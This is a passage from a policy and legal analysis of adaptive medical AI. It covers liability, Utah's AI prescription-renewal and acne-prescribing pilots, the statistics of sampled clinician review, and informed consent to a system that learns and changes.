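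A doctor who follows the software's recommendation can still be liable for the harm it causes. Suppose the system recommends a higher dose of B for a man whose notes mention recent fainting, and the doctor accepts without reading the notes. If a careful doctor would have read them and refused, the patient can claim for any injury the higher dose caused.

A doctor who rejects the system's advice can also face a claim. If a doctor refuses to raise a woman's dose of A and she later has a stroke, she would have to show that a careful doctor would have raised it and that this would probably have prevented the stroke. The log of the rejected recommendation could help her case, even if the doctor had a good reason that nobody recorded. Doctors may therefore accept doubtful advice to protect themselves, which would make their review less useful. Letting them record a short reason for each refusal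 would reduce the pressure to accept.

A doctor who approves dose changes in advance doesn't judge each one, so a court would probably examine whether the agreed range suited the patient and whether anyone monitored the results. The clinics could also be liable, for example if the committee added D before anyone had trained the nurses to monitor it.

Patients can also sue the maker over a defective design or an inadequate warning, although US courts don't always treat software as a product. For drugs and many devices, makers can often meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who is supposed to pass on what matters to the patient. This defence should be weaker when the system changes a dose without a doctor's review.

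The FDA route also affects the maker's liability. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that full premarket approval of a device blocks many state-law claims. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had allowed such claims against a device with the more common clearance, which is based on similarity to an earlier product. It may follow that changes within an authorised plan share the protection of a full approval. A maker that let its system learn beyond the plan would have a much weaker argument for that protection, because patients can still bring state claims over conduct that also breaches federal requirements.

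Learning also makes it harder to establish when a defect arose. US courts often judge a product as it was when it left the maker, so the maker of the blood-pressure system could argue that the software was sound at first and later learned a bad rule from the clinics' data. The EU's new Product Liability Directive largely rules out that argument for products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and takes into account the software's ability to keep learning. A maker remains liable for defects that arise after the sale if they come from software or updates under its control.

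## Utah's pilots of AI prescribing

Utah has started to waive some of its rules for companies that want to try AI prescribing. A 2024 state law created the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can sign a temporary agreement with a company if the agency that regulates the field also signs. The agency then stops enforcing certain state rules against that company. The first agreement on prescribing let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions that doctors had already written. In October 2026, another company's AI began issuing initial prescriptions for acne.

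### What the Doctronic agreement permits

Doctronic, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and the state's licensing division signed a 12-month contract on 23 and 24 October 2025. The published text is the office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The contract allows the AI to authorise the renewal of a Utah resident's prescription and send it to a pharmacist. The division promises not to treat this as unlawful conduct as long as Doctronic keeps to the terms.

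The division also promises not to act against a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on such a renewal, provided the doctor has no direct contact with the patient. This clause is hard to reconcile with the office's statement in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that the licensing standards for responsible clinicians "are untouched". Patients keep their right to sue.

The AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It may not start a drug, change a treatment plan or renew a controlled drug. In the blood-pressure clinics, it could renew drug A at the current dose but could not make even the small dose increases that doctors there approve in advance.

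The formulary attached to the agreement lists 192 drugs, from amlodipine for high blood pressure to vitamin E, and the AI may not renew anything else. It gives one or two conditions for each drug but no doses, and the ban mentions only unlisted drugs. Spironolactone, for example, is listed for heart failure and high blood pressure, but doctors also prescribe it off label for acne. The AI has to check why a patient takes a drug, but the agreement doesn't make clear whether it could renew spironolactone for acne.

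To get a renewal, a patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or its label. The software compares this with records from Surescripts, a national prescription network. It then asks whether the drug is still working, and about side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illness and any laboratory tests that are due.

The AI must escalate a case if Surescripts shows a newer prescription at a different dose, if the information conflicts, or if the patient may have a complication from the drug. It must also escalate cases that exceed "predetermined safety thresholds" for complexity. The agreement doesn't specify those thresholds, although changing them would change how much the software decides alone. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor's review.

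Before handling a request, Doctronic must tell the patient who runs the service, that the patient is dealing with generative AI, how the company will use and share the data, and how to complain to the state. The patient must acknowledge these disclosures. The company's proposal, which is part of the agreement, adds that patients will consent to take part. The required disclosures don't include whether a doctor will see the renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

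### Three phases and a model that can change

The amount of review falls as the number of patients grows.

| Phase | Patients in the original agreement | Doctors' review |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

*AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, January 2026) said that doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drugs. That is stricter than the signed text, which sets the threshold at 250 patients in total, but the state has since changed this rule. According to the office's FAQ, a group of drugs now leaves phase one only after 250 prescriptions within that group and with the office's approval.

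The formulary has nine classes. If each class counts as one group, doctors will check at least 2,250 prescriptions before the last class advances. They could still check few prescriptions for any one drug. The cardiovascular class contains about 40 drugs, so 250 prescriptions would average about six per drug.

The agreement requires Doctronic to report how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum rate. Utah's agreement with Legion Health, another company that renews prescriptions, does set minimum rates. PYMNTS's *Legion Health AI Cleared to Provide Faster Refills for Utah Patients* gives them as more than 98% for the first 250 renewals and more than 99% for the next 1,000, which allows at most 4 and 9 disagreements respectively.

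Doctronic's system can also change during the pilot. Under the proposal, the company will feed clinical outcomes back into the AI's training and regularly update its guidelines and safety settings. No clause requires an updated model to go back to phase one. The office has to approve amendments to the proposal in writing, but a retrained model probably wouldn't count as an amendment because the proposal already provides for retraining. The office can impose extra safeguards at any time and could demand a new review, but a new version doesn't automatically require one. An FDA change plan, by contrast, would have to specify how the maker tests each update.

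TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that Michelle Mello, a health policy scholar at Stanford, is concerned that vendors may make significant changes to a tool after its adoption without facing the same scrutiny again. If Doctronic's model were retrained, the formulary would still exclude new drugs, but the model might become more willing to renew a listed blood thinner for someone with unusual bruising.

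### What the reviews can detect

Suppose doctors check renewals for 250 patients and find no serious errors. The usual upper limit for the true error rate, p, comes from

(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05,

which gives about 1.2%. In other words, a system that made a serious error in 1.2% of cases would still have a 5% chance of getting through 250 cases without one. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include 1,200 serious errors. The limit falls as doctors check more cases.

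| Cases checked without a serious error | Highest rate still plausible |
| --- | --- |
| 6 (the average for one cardiovascular drug) | 39% |
| 250 (phase one in the original agreement) | 1.2% |
| 1,250 (phases one and two in the original agreement) | 0.24% |
| 2,250 (250 in each of nine classes) | 0.13% |

These figures hold only if the model stays the same and doctors recognise every serious error. If automation bias led doctors to miss half of these errors, finding none in 250 cases would be consistent with a serious error rate of about 2.4%.

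Doctors are much less likely to catch serious errors in phase three. If the AI handles 1,000 renewals a month and doctors check 5% of them, they see 50. If one renewal in 1,000 contains a serious error, the chance that they see one in a given month is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%. Over a year, the chance is about 45%, and by then around 12 patients would have received a renewal with a serious error. Checking 10% instead would raise the monthly chance to just under 10%.

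The sample is better at detecting a large deterioration. If retraining raised the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, a month's sample of 50 would have about a 40% chance of containing an error, and three months' samples would have a 78% chance. In those three months, about 30 patients would have received a wrong renewal. Doctors could find more of the serious errors with the same effort by checking renewals of blood thinners more often than those of vitamins.

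Doctronic also plans to have a language model review every conversation. This could find errors that the monthly sample misses, unless both models have the same weaknesses. Pharmacists see which renewals come from the AI and may catch some errors, but they don't have the patient's full medical record.

### Results so far

Doctronic supported its proposal with a study comparing its AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care telehealth visits. Both of the company's founders were co-authors. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81% of cases, and the treatment plans matched in 99.2%, so about 95 diagnoses differed but only 4 treatment plans did. Many of the patients with differing diagnoses may have needed the same treatment under either one, or loosely similar plans may have been counted as matches. Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses judged the AI superior in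 36.1% of them.

The AI's agreement with clinicians in urgent care is weak evidence about renewals. Urgent-care patients usually arrive with a new complaint, whereas a renewal depends on whether a long-standing treatment still suits the patient. Agreement with a clinician also doesn't show that the patient got better.

TechTarget reports that after five months of the pilot, the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28%. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%. At those rates, 1,000 requests would lead to about 720 recommended renewals, including about 65 that a doctor would not have approved without further checks. In phase two, those 65 would go to the pharmacy before any doctor saw them.

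An agreement rate of 91% would be well below Legion's 98% threshold, although the two companies may measure agreement differently. Doctors considered 31% of the AI's escalations unnecessary, but the office described this caution as appropriate for a new system.

The state gave the medical licensing board a different comparison in its slides, *Healthcare AI*, which report that clinicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other, but give no figures. Agreement can be high by chance. Two doctors who each approved 90% of requests at random would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82).

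About three months into the pilot, the office's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had analysed the disagreements between its AI and the doctors and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". Third-party red-teamers found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, but the office considered harm to typical users unlikely. The office also acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most outcome measures for later phases. According to the slides, an independent evaluation has begun.

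The state has also removed drugs from the formulary. The FAQ lists flecainide, for irregular heartbeat, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache tablets. The slides mention one removed drug, and The Insider's *В штате США Юта ИИ будет выписывать рецепты без надзора человека*, a Russian-language summary of a July 2026 Associated Press report, says "several". Two is the best-supported number because the FAQ identifies the drugs.

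According to the same summary, doctors were still checking every decision in July, while Doctronic was preparing to withdraw them. The agreement's initial 12-month term ended in late October. Doctronic could request one extension of up to a year, and the office had to decide before the term ended. Late that month, the FAQ still described continuation as the office's decision but did not report an outcome, so it was unclear whether the waiver was still in force. Without an extension, the ordinary state rules apply to Doctronic again.

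### The dispute with the licensing board

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. It complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. Its letter dates the agreement to 6 January, when the news became public, but the parties had signed it about ten weeks earlier.

The board's medical objection was that a renewal is a clinical decision. A doctor has to consider whether the drug still works, whether the dose needs changing and whether new side effects or interactions have appeared. Without that assessment, patients may remain on outdated treatment for months or years, even if the AI never breaks its rules. For example, if a patient's blood pressure is still 150/95 on amlodipine, the AI is allowed to renew the same dose, but that may be the wrong treatment.

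The state refused the next day. In its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), the Utah Department of Commerce said that a doctor reviewed every renewal in phase one, so the pilot already met the standard of care. It added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that the AI had to carry out a full assessment and that the state could cancel the pilot at any time. It described the board's role as advisory, but invited the board to review the results and help assess future proposals.

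The state's main answer holds only for phase one. The board was also worried about the later period, when doctors would no longer review each renewal beforehand. For that period, the state relied on the evidence that phase one would produce. But as the calculations show, even if 250 cases had no serious errors, the true error rate could still be high enough to harm many people in wider use.

Public Citizen (2026), a consumer organisation, backed the suspension in May. It argued that doctors under pressure might approve the AI's output without checking it properly, and that there was limited independent evidence on renewing prescriptions for chronic conditions. It asked medical boards to require records of when doctors intervene or reject the AI's decisions.

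The office had meanwhile considered another criticism, that Doctronic's AI often works without the patient's full medical record. In a memorandum of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) explained that Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has received, but may not show recent blood tests, blood-pressure readings or a doctor's decision to stop a drug. It considered three options:

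- Doctronic could renew a prescription only if it obtained the patient's record or the patient accepted a free telehealth appointment.
- Doctronic would recommend both routes and record the reason if a patient declined.
- The rules would stay the same.

The office recommended the second option. It was concerned that a strict requirement would shut out people without a regular doctor, who by one estimate make up 22% of Utah adults. It also noted that Utah pharmacists may already give some emergency refills without seeing a patient's full record. The memorandum cites an estimate that missed medication is associated with 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. Nobody has shown that Doctronic's service reduces that number.

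The memorandum acknowledges that missing records matter most in chronic care, which is what Doctronic's pilot covers. It defends the softer rule partly on the grounds that doctors review every renewal in phase one, but a full record would be most useful after that review ends. It also says the formulary excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memorandum lists laboratory values relevant to metformin and statins, which are both on the formulary.

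The office proposed tighter rules for the riskier drugs. For apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, the AI would ask about bleeding, new interacting drugs and planned procedures before each refill. Any worrying answer would send the case to a doctor. The first refill would last 30 days, and the patient would have to see a doctor at about day 90. The AI could never renew a short course of steroids by itself. These rules would limit when and for whom the AI may renew a drug, which the original list of drug names did not do.

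The memorandum also criticised Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for renewals under the pilot. Its FAQ now says companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm and must have insurance or cover the risk themselves.

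### Acne prescriptions and another refill pilot

Nolla Health's year-long pilot, which began on 5 October 2026, goes further because the AI chooses a treatment. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) explains that patients scan their face with an app and enter their medical history. The software scores the acne, picks one of eight topical medicines, and sends the prescription to a pharmacy. The company says the software can select only from preapproved treatment pathways. Its choice of medicine resembles the blood-pressure system's choice among A, B and C more closely than Doctronic's renewals do.

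The software must block or escalate anyone who is under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, has severe acne or organ impairment, or has a known reason not to use the drugs. It can't order tablets, hormonal treatment or isotretinoin, a powerful acne drug. These are hard constraints, but some depend on the patient's answers, so the software can't exclude a woman who doesn't yet know she is pregnant.

Accounts of the three stages differ. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes more frequent checks than the other two sources do.

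| Stage | State's FAQ | HealthDay | ASCO AI in Oncology |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | Two doctors approve every prescription beforehand | A doctor reviews prescriptions for the first 100 patients beforehand | Same as HealthDay |
| Two | Weekly review afterwards | Weekly review afterwards, next 400 patients | Daily review afterwards, 500 patients |
| Three | Monthly check of at least 10% | Monthly check of at least 10% | Weekly check of a sample |

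To leave stage one, Nolla must apply to the state and show at least 95% agreement with doctors, with no missed exclusions, "across hundreds of cases". The number of cases matters because a small sample could meet this standard by chance. If doctors really agreed with the AI 92% of the time, it would have about an 18% chance of reaching 95% in 100 cases. No missed exclusions in 100 cases would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to 3%. Nolla's own figure is that clinicians have agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in real cases.

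The 95% threshold is lower than Legion's. This may be reasonable, because acne creams carry less risk than many drugs for long-term illness. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says their most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, doubts that AI can meet the standards for practising medicine alone.

The state also seems to have learned from its dispute with the licensing board. Nolla met the board before approval, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. After a severe adverse event, the company must notify regulators within 24 hours and return to full review by doctors.

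August AI's pilot is closer to Doctronic's. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) says the system will renew long-term prescriptions for stable adults for up to 90 days. Before renewing, it will check Surescripts and screen for drug interactions, gaps in treatment and suicidality. It is not allowed to start a drug or change a dose. At first, clinicians will check renewals before they are issued, and August AI needs regulators' written approval to reduce that oversight. The pilot had not begun by 8 October.

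### The federal objection

Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that a state can waive its own requirements but not federal ones. Gerke, Cohen and Parikh had already argued in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2026 that federal law may not allow the Doctronic pilot. The software may be a medical device that needs FDA authorisation, and federal law may reserve prescribing for licensed people.

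Utah's agreement with Doctronic leaves the company responsible for any federal permission it needs. Zach Boyd, who directs the office, said in January that the state would "take care of our side" and leave the FDA to decide its own position.

The state can partly answer the question of who prescribes, because each prescription carries a licensed doctor's name. According to the FAQ, the doctor approves it either directly or through a protocol set for the AI. This answer is convincing in phase one, when a doctor accepts each renewal, but much less so later, when the named doctor may never have seen the order. A protocol resembles a standing order, but the software carrying it out has no licence. With Nolla, the AI also chooses the drug, so there is no earlier doctor's prescription to rely on.

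The FDA has so far stayed out of the dispute. In January, it declined to comment on the Doctronic pilot and said the matter fell outside its regulatory authority. By July, according to The Insider, it had said it had not authorised any AI chatbot but intended to take a restrained approach. Lowell Schiller, a former FDA chief counsel, thinks the agency might defer to the states, as it has with medical marijuana, or might later require authorisation. Utah's waivers would not protect the companies from such a requirement.

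## What patients are asked to consent to

In Utah's first pilot, patients must acknowledge that they are dealing with an AI before it renews a prescription. For an adaptive system, this acknowledgement would cover only a small part of what the patient is agreeing to. Verdict's *Is Informed Consent Necessary When Artificial Intelligence Is Used for Patient Care* (2024) points out that people relate to a medical AI as patients, data donors, learning subjects and sometimes research subjects. Agreeing to one of these roles doesn't mean agreeing to the others.

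### Four objects of consent

Suppose a doctor enrols a 72-year-old woman in the blood-pressure system. The doctor explains drug A, its side effects and the alternatives, and she consents to the treatment by agreeing to take A and to try B or C if A doesn't work. The doctor should also mention drug D if it would be a reasonable choice for her, because the doctor can prescribe it even though the system can't.

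Consent to a treatment is separate from consent to an AI choosing it. A patient might accept a higher dose of a drug from her doctor but object if software raised it overnight. The drug and dose would be the same, but no clinician would have checked whether the increase suited her that day.

The system needs the patient's readings to set her dose, but the maker may also use them to retrain the model and sell the new version to other clinics. Her care doesn't depend on her data being used for retraining, so agreeing to treatment doesn't imply agreeing to that use. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* likewise separates consent to an intervention from the lawful use of data. The law doesn't always require consent for such use. For example, US privacy rules let researchers use de-identified records without the patient's authorisation.

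Finally, the system might give her a treatment partly to learn from the result. The clinics' records contain few women over seventy who took B. Suppose the system estimates that A controls blood pressure in 60% of them and B in 50%, but the estimate for B is very uncertain. If it gives B to 20% of these women to learn more, each woman's expected chance of control falls by 0.2 × 10 = 2 percentage points. If B turns out to control 70%, giving it to the next 1,000 women instead of A would bring 100 more under control. This may be worthwhile for the clinics' patients as a whole, but the women treated first have the lower expected chance of control. If she has agreed only to take whichever of A, B and C suits her best, she hasn't agreed to be given a treatment partly so that the system can learn from it.

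### What a doctor has to disclose

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a surgeon had not told a 19-year-old that a back operation carried a small risk of paralysis. A federal appeals court held that doctors must disclose a risk if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant when deciding on the treatment. Other US courts ask what a reasonable doctor would disclose. *Informed Consent and Medical Artificial Intelligence* (Cohen, 2020) reports that the states are about evenly divided between the two standards. Some states require informed consent only for surgery and other invasive procedures, so the duty might not apply to blood-pressure tablets there.

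The UK Supreme Court adopted a similar patient-based test in *Montgomery v. Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), a case about a woman with diabetes whose doctor had not warned her of the risks of a vaginal birth. The court held that a risk is also material if the doctor knows, or should know, that the particular patient would consider it significant. If a woman tells her doctor that she wouldn't trust a computer with her medicines, that could make the AI's role material for her even if most patients wouldn't mind.

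Both tests are mainly about the risks of a treatment, and it isn't obvious that the use of AI is such a risk. Cohen concludes that US doctors generally don't breach informed consent law by failing to mention that AI helped them reach a recommendation. Doctors also draw on lectures, journal articles and their last thirty patients, and it would seem odd to list all of these to a patient. One objection is that relying on an opaque AI is more like consulting a Magic 8-Ball, which any patient would want to know about. Cohen replies that doctors can prescribe aspirin without explaining how it works, because they have good reason to believe it works. Testing or regulatory review could provide the same assurance for an AI.

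Other comparisons favour disclosure. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (1983), a patient chose one surgeon but the surgeon's colleagues operated instead, and the New Jersey Supreme Court held that the patient could sue. Cohen thinks this comparison becomes stronger the more automatically doctors adopt an AI's recommendation. In *Moore v. Regents of California* (1990), a doctor had not told a patient that he planned to develop a cell line from the patient's spleen. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose research or financial interests that may affect their judgement.

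The blood-pressure system is close to Cohen's exceptions. When it changes a dose without review, it replaces the doctor's decision instead of informing it. If it explores, the reasoning in *Moore* applies fairly directly, because the patient's drug is chosen partly for what can be learned from it.

Verdict rejects the comparison with journal articles and argues that patients should know when a clinician has collaborated with an AI. In *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning*, Hatherley (2024) denies that clinicians have an ethical duty to disclose this. He argues that hospitals should fix an unreliable system or not use it, and that a disclosure rule could help them pass the responsibility to patients. He also considers a proposed right to refuse AI. The strong version covers any use of AI in diagnosis or treatment planning, and the weak version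 covers only decisions made entirely by AI. Hatherley finds the argument for the strong version implausibly broad.

His argument is about locked systems that support a clinician's decision, so it doesn't settle the question for a system that learns or acts alone. Even the weak right to refuse would cover a dose change that no clinician reviews, and patients can't use that right if they don't know about the system.

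Between these positions, Michelle Mello and colleagues argue for deciding tool by tool. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* reports their warning that disclosing every tool would be impractical and could overwhelm patients and erode their trust. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* treats an AI's influence as material when its output is a reason for selecting, excluding or prioritising a treatment. This test covers the blood-pressure system but not a spelling aid. *AI-Enhanced Healthcare* adds that honesty can require disclosure to a patient who cares about AI even where the law doesn't, since few patients will think to ask.

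*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* explains that since 2 August 2026 the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, and that an Italian law of 2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care. In the United States, by contrast, Sara Gerke told Medical Economics in *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025) that there is little case law and that current doctrine doesn't necessarily require disclosure in most cases.

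Even where there is a duty to disclose, a patient who sues for breach of informed consent must usually show that the undisclosed risk caused harm and that disclosure would have changed the decision. A woman who received B as an experiment and did well on it would probably have no claim, so the clinics can't rely on lawsuits to reveal poor disclosure.

### When learning becomes research

US federal rules define research as a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. Research on people normally needs approval from an ethics board and the participants' consent. The board can waive consent under certain conditions, including that the risk is minimal and that the study would be impracticable without the waiver.

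When the system raises the woman's dose of A because her readings are still high, it uses what it has learned only to treat her, so this is ordinary care. Giving her B to fill a gap in the records is much closer to research. Whether retraining the model on everyone's records counts as care or research is disputed.

If training a model on patients' data is research before launch, it is arguably still research once the product is on sale, because the process is the same. The maker also gains from having more patients, especially unusual ones, so it has a reason to encourage use of the system even when the system isn't the best choice. It might want extra blood tests that improve the model but make no difference to the patient's care. An update that fits the majority better can make treatment worse for some of the people whose data contributed to it.

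The main argument against counting every update as research is that clinics would need ethics approval and perhaps written consent, and some useful systems would no longer be worth running. Clinics also routinely study their own results to improve local care, usually without treating this as research. This second argument is weaker when the system's maker uses the results to improve a product for patients elsewhere.

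In 2013, Ruth Faden, Nancy Kass and colleagues challenged the distinction between research and treatment. They defended the learning health system, in which hospitals learn continuously from the care they give, and argued that the label "research" is a poor guide to risk. A doctor can switch patients between two drugs out of habit without any review, while a careful comparison of the same drugs needs full approval. The group proposed that oversight should depend on the risks and burdens an activity adds, and that patients have some obligation to contribute to learning that benefits everyone.

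Critics reply that the distinction protects patients from more than physical risk. A doctor is supposed to put the patient first, while a researcher also wants an answer, and a patient should know when the person choosing the treatment has both aims. An obligation to contribute is also harder to justify when a private company owns the resulting model.

Both sides drew on SUPPORT, a US trial that randomly assigned about 1,300 extremely premature infants to a blood oxygen range of 85–89% or 91–95%. Doctors already used both ranges. In the lower group, 19.9% of infants died before leaving hospital, compared with 16.2% in the higher group. Severe eye disease affected 8.6% of survivors in the lower group and 17.9% in the higher group. In 2013, the federal Office for Human Research Protections criticised the consent forms for not adequately explaining such risks to parents.

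The trial's defenders, including Faden and Kass, argued that the infants faced no more risk than in ordinary care, where doctors chose between the same ranges without good evidence. They concluded that rules designed for experimental drugs do not suit comparisons of accepted treatments. In 2014, Faden, Kass and Tom Beauchamp argued that some low-risk comparisons could proceed with simplified consent or, in a well-run learning health system, with only a general notice to patients.

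The critics concluded that being assigned to a treatment can be a risk even when the treatment is standard. Random assignment changed which oxygen range many infants received, and the trial was designed to compare outcomes that included death and eye damage. The critics have the better argument about disclosure, because a parent could reasonably care about either outcome. The defenders' point about evidence is also important, because without the trial, doctors would have kept choosing between the ranges without knowing about the difference in deaths.

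For the blood-pressure clinics, this means that exploration between A and B isn't ordinary care just because both are on the approved list. The clinics could ask whether learning changes what happens to the patient. If she would have received the same drug, tests and visits anyway, the main issue is the use of her data, and a lighter form of review may be enough. If learning changes her treatment, the learning should have ethics approval and her consent. The legal definition of research may be wider, because it depends on the activity's purpose as well as its effect on her.

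*Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* proposes running continually learning systems in trials with a control group to show whether they help, but would also allow their use without one. A trial with a control group would make it clear to patients that they are taking part in research. The paper also warns that the risks of continual learning may outweigh the benefits when no human is in the loop. In *How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine* (Mitchell, 2024), Anthony Weiss, a hospital chief medical officer, suggests supervising such systems as attending physicians supervise trainees. Patients are used to trainees who learn by treating them, but unlike a trainee's mistake, an adaptive system's mistake could change treatment in every other clinic after the next update.

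### Consent to a system that changes

A patient who agrees to use the system in January may be using a different model by July. The clinics could ask for consent in several ways.

| Form of consent | What the patient agrees to | What happens after an update | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific | One version with stated drugs and functions | The patient must agree again | Requests become constant if the software changes often |
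| Broad | The system and future changes within stated limits | Consent continues | Nobody can describe the future changes in detail |
| Tiered | Each use separately, such as AI dosing but not exploration | Consent continues for the uses that haven't changed | The clinics must run the system differently for different patients |
| Renewable | The system for a fixed period or until a listed change | The patient decides again | Some patients won't answer |

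Non-response could quickly undermine renewable consent. If the clinics ask after every six-monthly update and 80% of enrolled patients answer yes each time, only about 33% (0.8⁵) will still be enrolled after five updates. Treating silence as a yes would avoid this, but silence from a patient, like silence from a doctor, is not a decision.

Specific consent doesn't work for a system that updates daily. Broad consent works better, but only if the limits are meaningful to patients. "It will never start a drug other than A, B or C" is a promise the clinics can enforce with an action mask, whereas patients learn almost nothing from "the system may improve over time". The most workable arrangement is probably to offer patients separate choices at enrolment, obtain broad consent to minor updates, and request consent again when a change affects one of those choices.

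| Change | Should it reopen consent? |
| --- | --- |
| Retraining that passes the agreed tests | No, a notice is enough |
| Switches from A to B no longer need a clinician's agreement | Yes, to the AI as decision-maker |
| The maker starts using patients' readings for another product | Yes, to the use of data |
| The system starts exploring between A and B | Yes, to treatment for learning, after ethics review |
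| The committee adds D | Yes, to the treatment, before a patient first takes D |

An update that improves average results but harms patients over seventy is a harder case. The clinics should first decide whether they can justify using the updated system for those patients. If they can, perhaps because it still does better than the available doctors, they should tell those patients about the change and offer them another way to get treatment.

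When software learns continuously, there is no obvious point at which to ask patients to consent again. The clinics could run the same 1,000 past cases through it every month and count how often its choice of drug differs from its choice at enrolment. If 50 cases differ, the committee might review the change and decide whether to contact patients. This threshold is arbitrary, but the clinics should set one in advance.

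*Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics* proposes a disclosure process that takes only 60 to 90 seconds. It includes a one-sentence disclosure, a short label covering the system's purpose and limits, and an optional longer explanation. The patient then repeats the main points in their own words and can choose review by humans only. The suggested sentence says that AI will assist the clinician and that "a human remains responsible for your care". This would mislead the blood-pressure patients unless someone added that the software can change their dose before a clinician sees the change.

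### Refusal and patients who cannot consent

Consent means little if the patient can't realistically refuse. The woman could refuse exploration or the use of her data for retraining with little disadvantage to herself, provided the clinics can switch these off for her. Refusing AI dosing is harder because a doctor then has to set her doses. If the software responds within a day and the next appointment is in six weeks, she may accept the AI only because her blood pressure needs treatment sooner.

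*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* argues that clinicians should respect a patient's refusal when a clinically reasonable alternative exists, without unjustified delay or inferior care. Cohen considers a future in which no accessible doctor works without AI, so patients who refused it might get no care at all. He doubts that this would wrong them if AI produced better results, because patients have no claim to outdated tests either. His answer is reasonable for AI as decision-maker, but it doesn't extend to exploration, because clinics can leave that out without depriving the patient of treatment.

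If a patient withdraws, the clinics can stop using her new readings, but removing what a trained model has already learned from her may be difficult or impossible. The clinics should tell her this when she enrols.

Adults with dementia may be in the approved patient group but unable to consent. A legally authorised representative can usually consent to treatment for them, and parents can do so for children. Research rules are stricter. For example, US rules generally allow research that exposes children to substantially more than minimal risk only if it offers the child a prospect of direct benefit. For patients who can't consent, the clinics could therefore allow AI dosing if the representative and the doctor both agree, but leave exploration off by default.

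But excluding these patients completely would leave the system with little data on how the drugs affect people with dementia. A separate study with its own safeguards is a better way to collect that data than exploration during routine care. A patient who loses capacity after enrolling can't renew her consent, so the doctor should ask her at enrolment what she would want to happen in that case.

### Whether patients can replace clinician approval

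Some people would accept AI treatment without a doctor, and the best argument for letting them is that it could give them care they would otherwise struggle to get. A man with a blood pressure of 170/100 and no regular doctor might reasonably prefer an imperfect system to months without treatment. Adults also take medical risks without asking a doctor when they buy painkillers in a shop.

A patient who consents decides that a treatment is acceptable, but a clinician must still judge whether it is suitable. If a patient has weak kidneys and doesn't know it, agreeing to a drug that harms kidneys won't make it any safer. Cohen notes that when researchers test patients' understanding, most don't understand the information they were given, even after well-designed consent procedures.

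Spector-Bagdady and London (2025), in *Disclosure as Absolution in Medicine*, argue more generally that consent can make permissible a choice that depends on the patient's values, but can't make up for a lack of evidence that a tool is safe, effective and fair. They would establish safety, effectiveness and fairness first, then ask which uses need consent. They also criticise forms that patients must sign to receive any care. If they are right, the clinics couldn't justify an untested update by having patients accept the risk.

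Bias is a difficult case for this view. *Race in the Machine* argues that patients of colour should be told during the consent process that medical AI probably encodes past inequities in care. Hatherley would address the bias before the system is used, and objects that nobody asks doctors to disclose their own biases. Cohen sees some role for disclosure when a system works less well for one group than for others but still better than the alternative. The information could help a patient decide, but clinics would still have a duty to improve the system.

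Patients can buy some medicines without a prescription because a regulator has judged that most people can use them safely by following the label, not because consent can replace a clinician. A similar arrangement for AI would require the patient's consent as well as a regulator's approval of a particular drug, a particular group of patients and the software's checks.

The same applies to drug D. If the woman reads about it and tells the system she wants it, she gives the system only one of the permissions it lacks. Consent is also insufficient by itself under European data protection law, since a person who explicitly agrees to a fully automated decision generally keeps the right to human intervention.

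### What patients say they want

Most US adults say they want to be told when AI is used in their care. Stanford Health Policy's *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites recent surveys in which 60% of adults said they would be uncomfortable with their doctor relying on AI, and 63% said it was "very true" that they would want to be notified. Only one-third trusted health systems to use AI responsibly.

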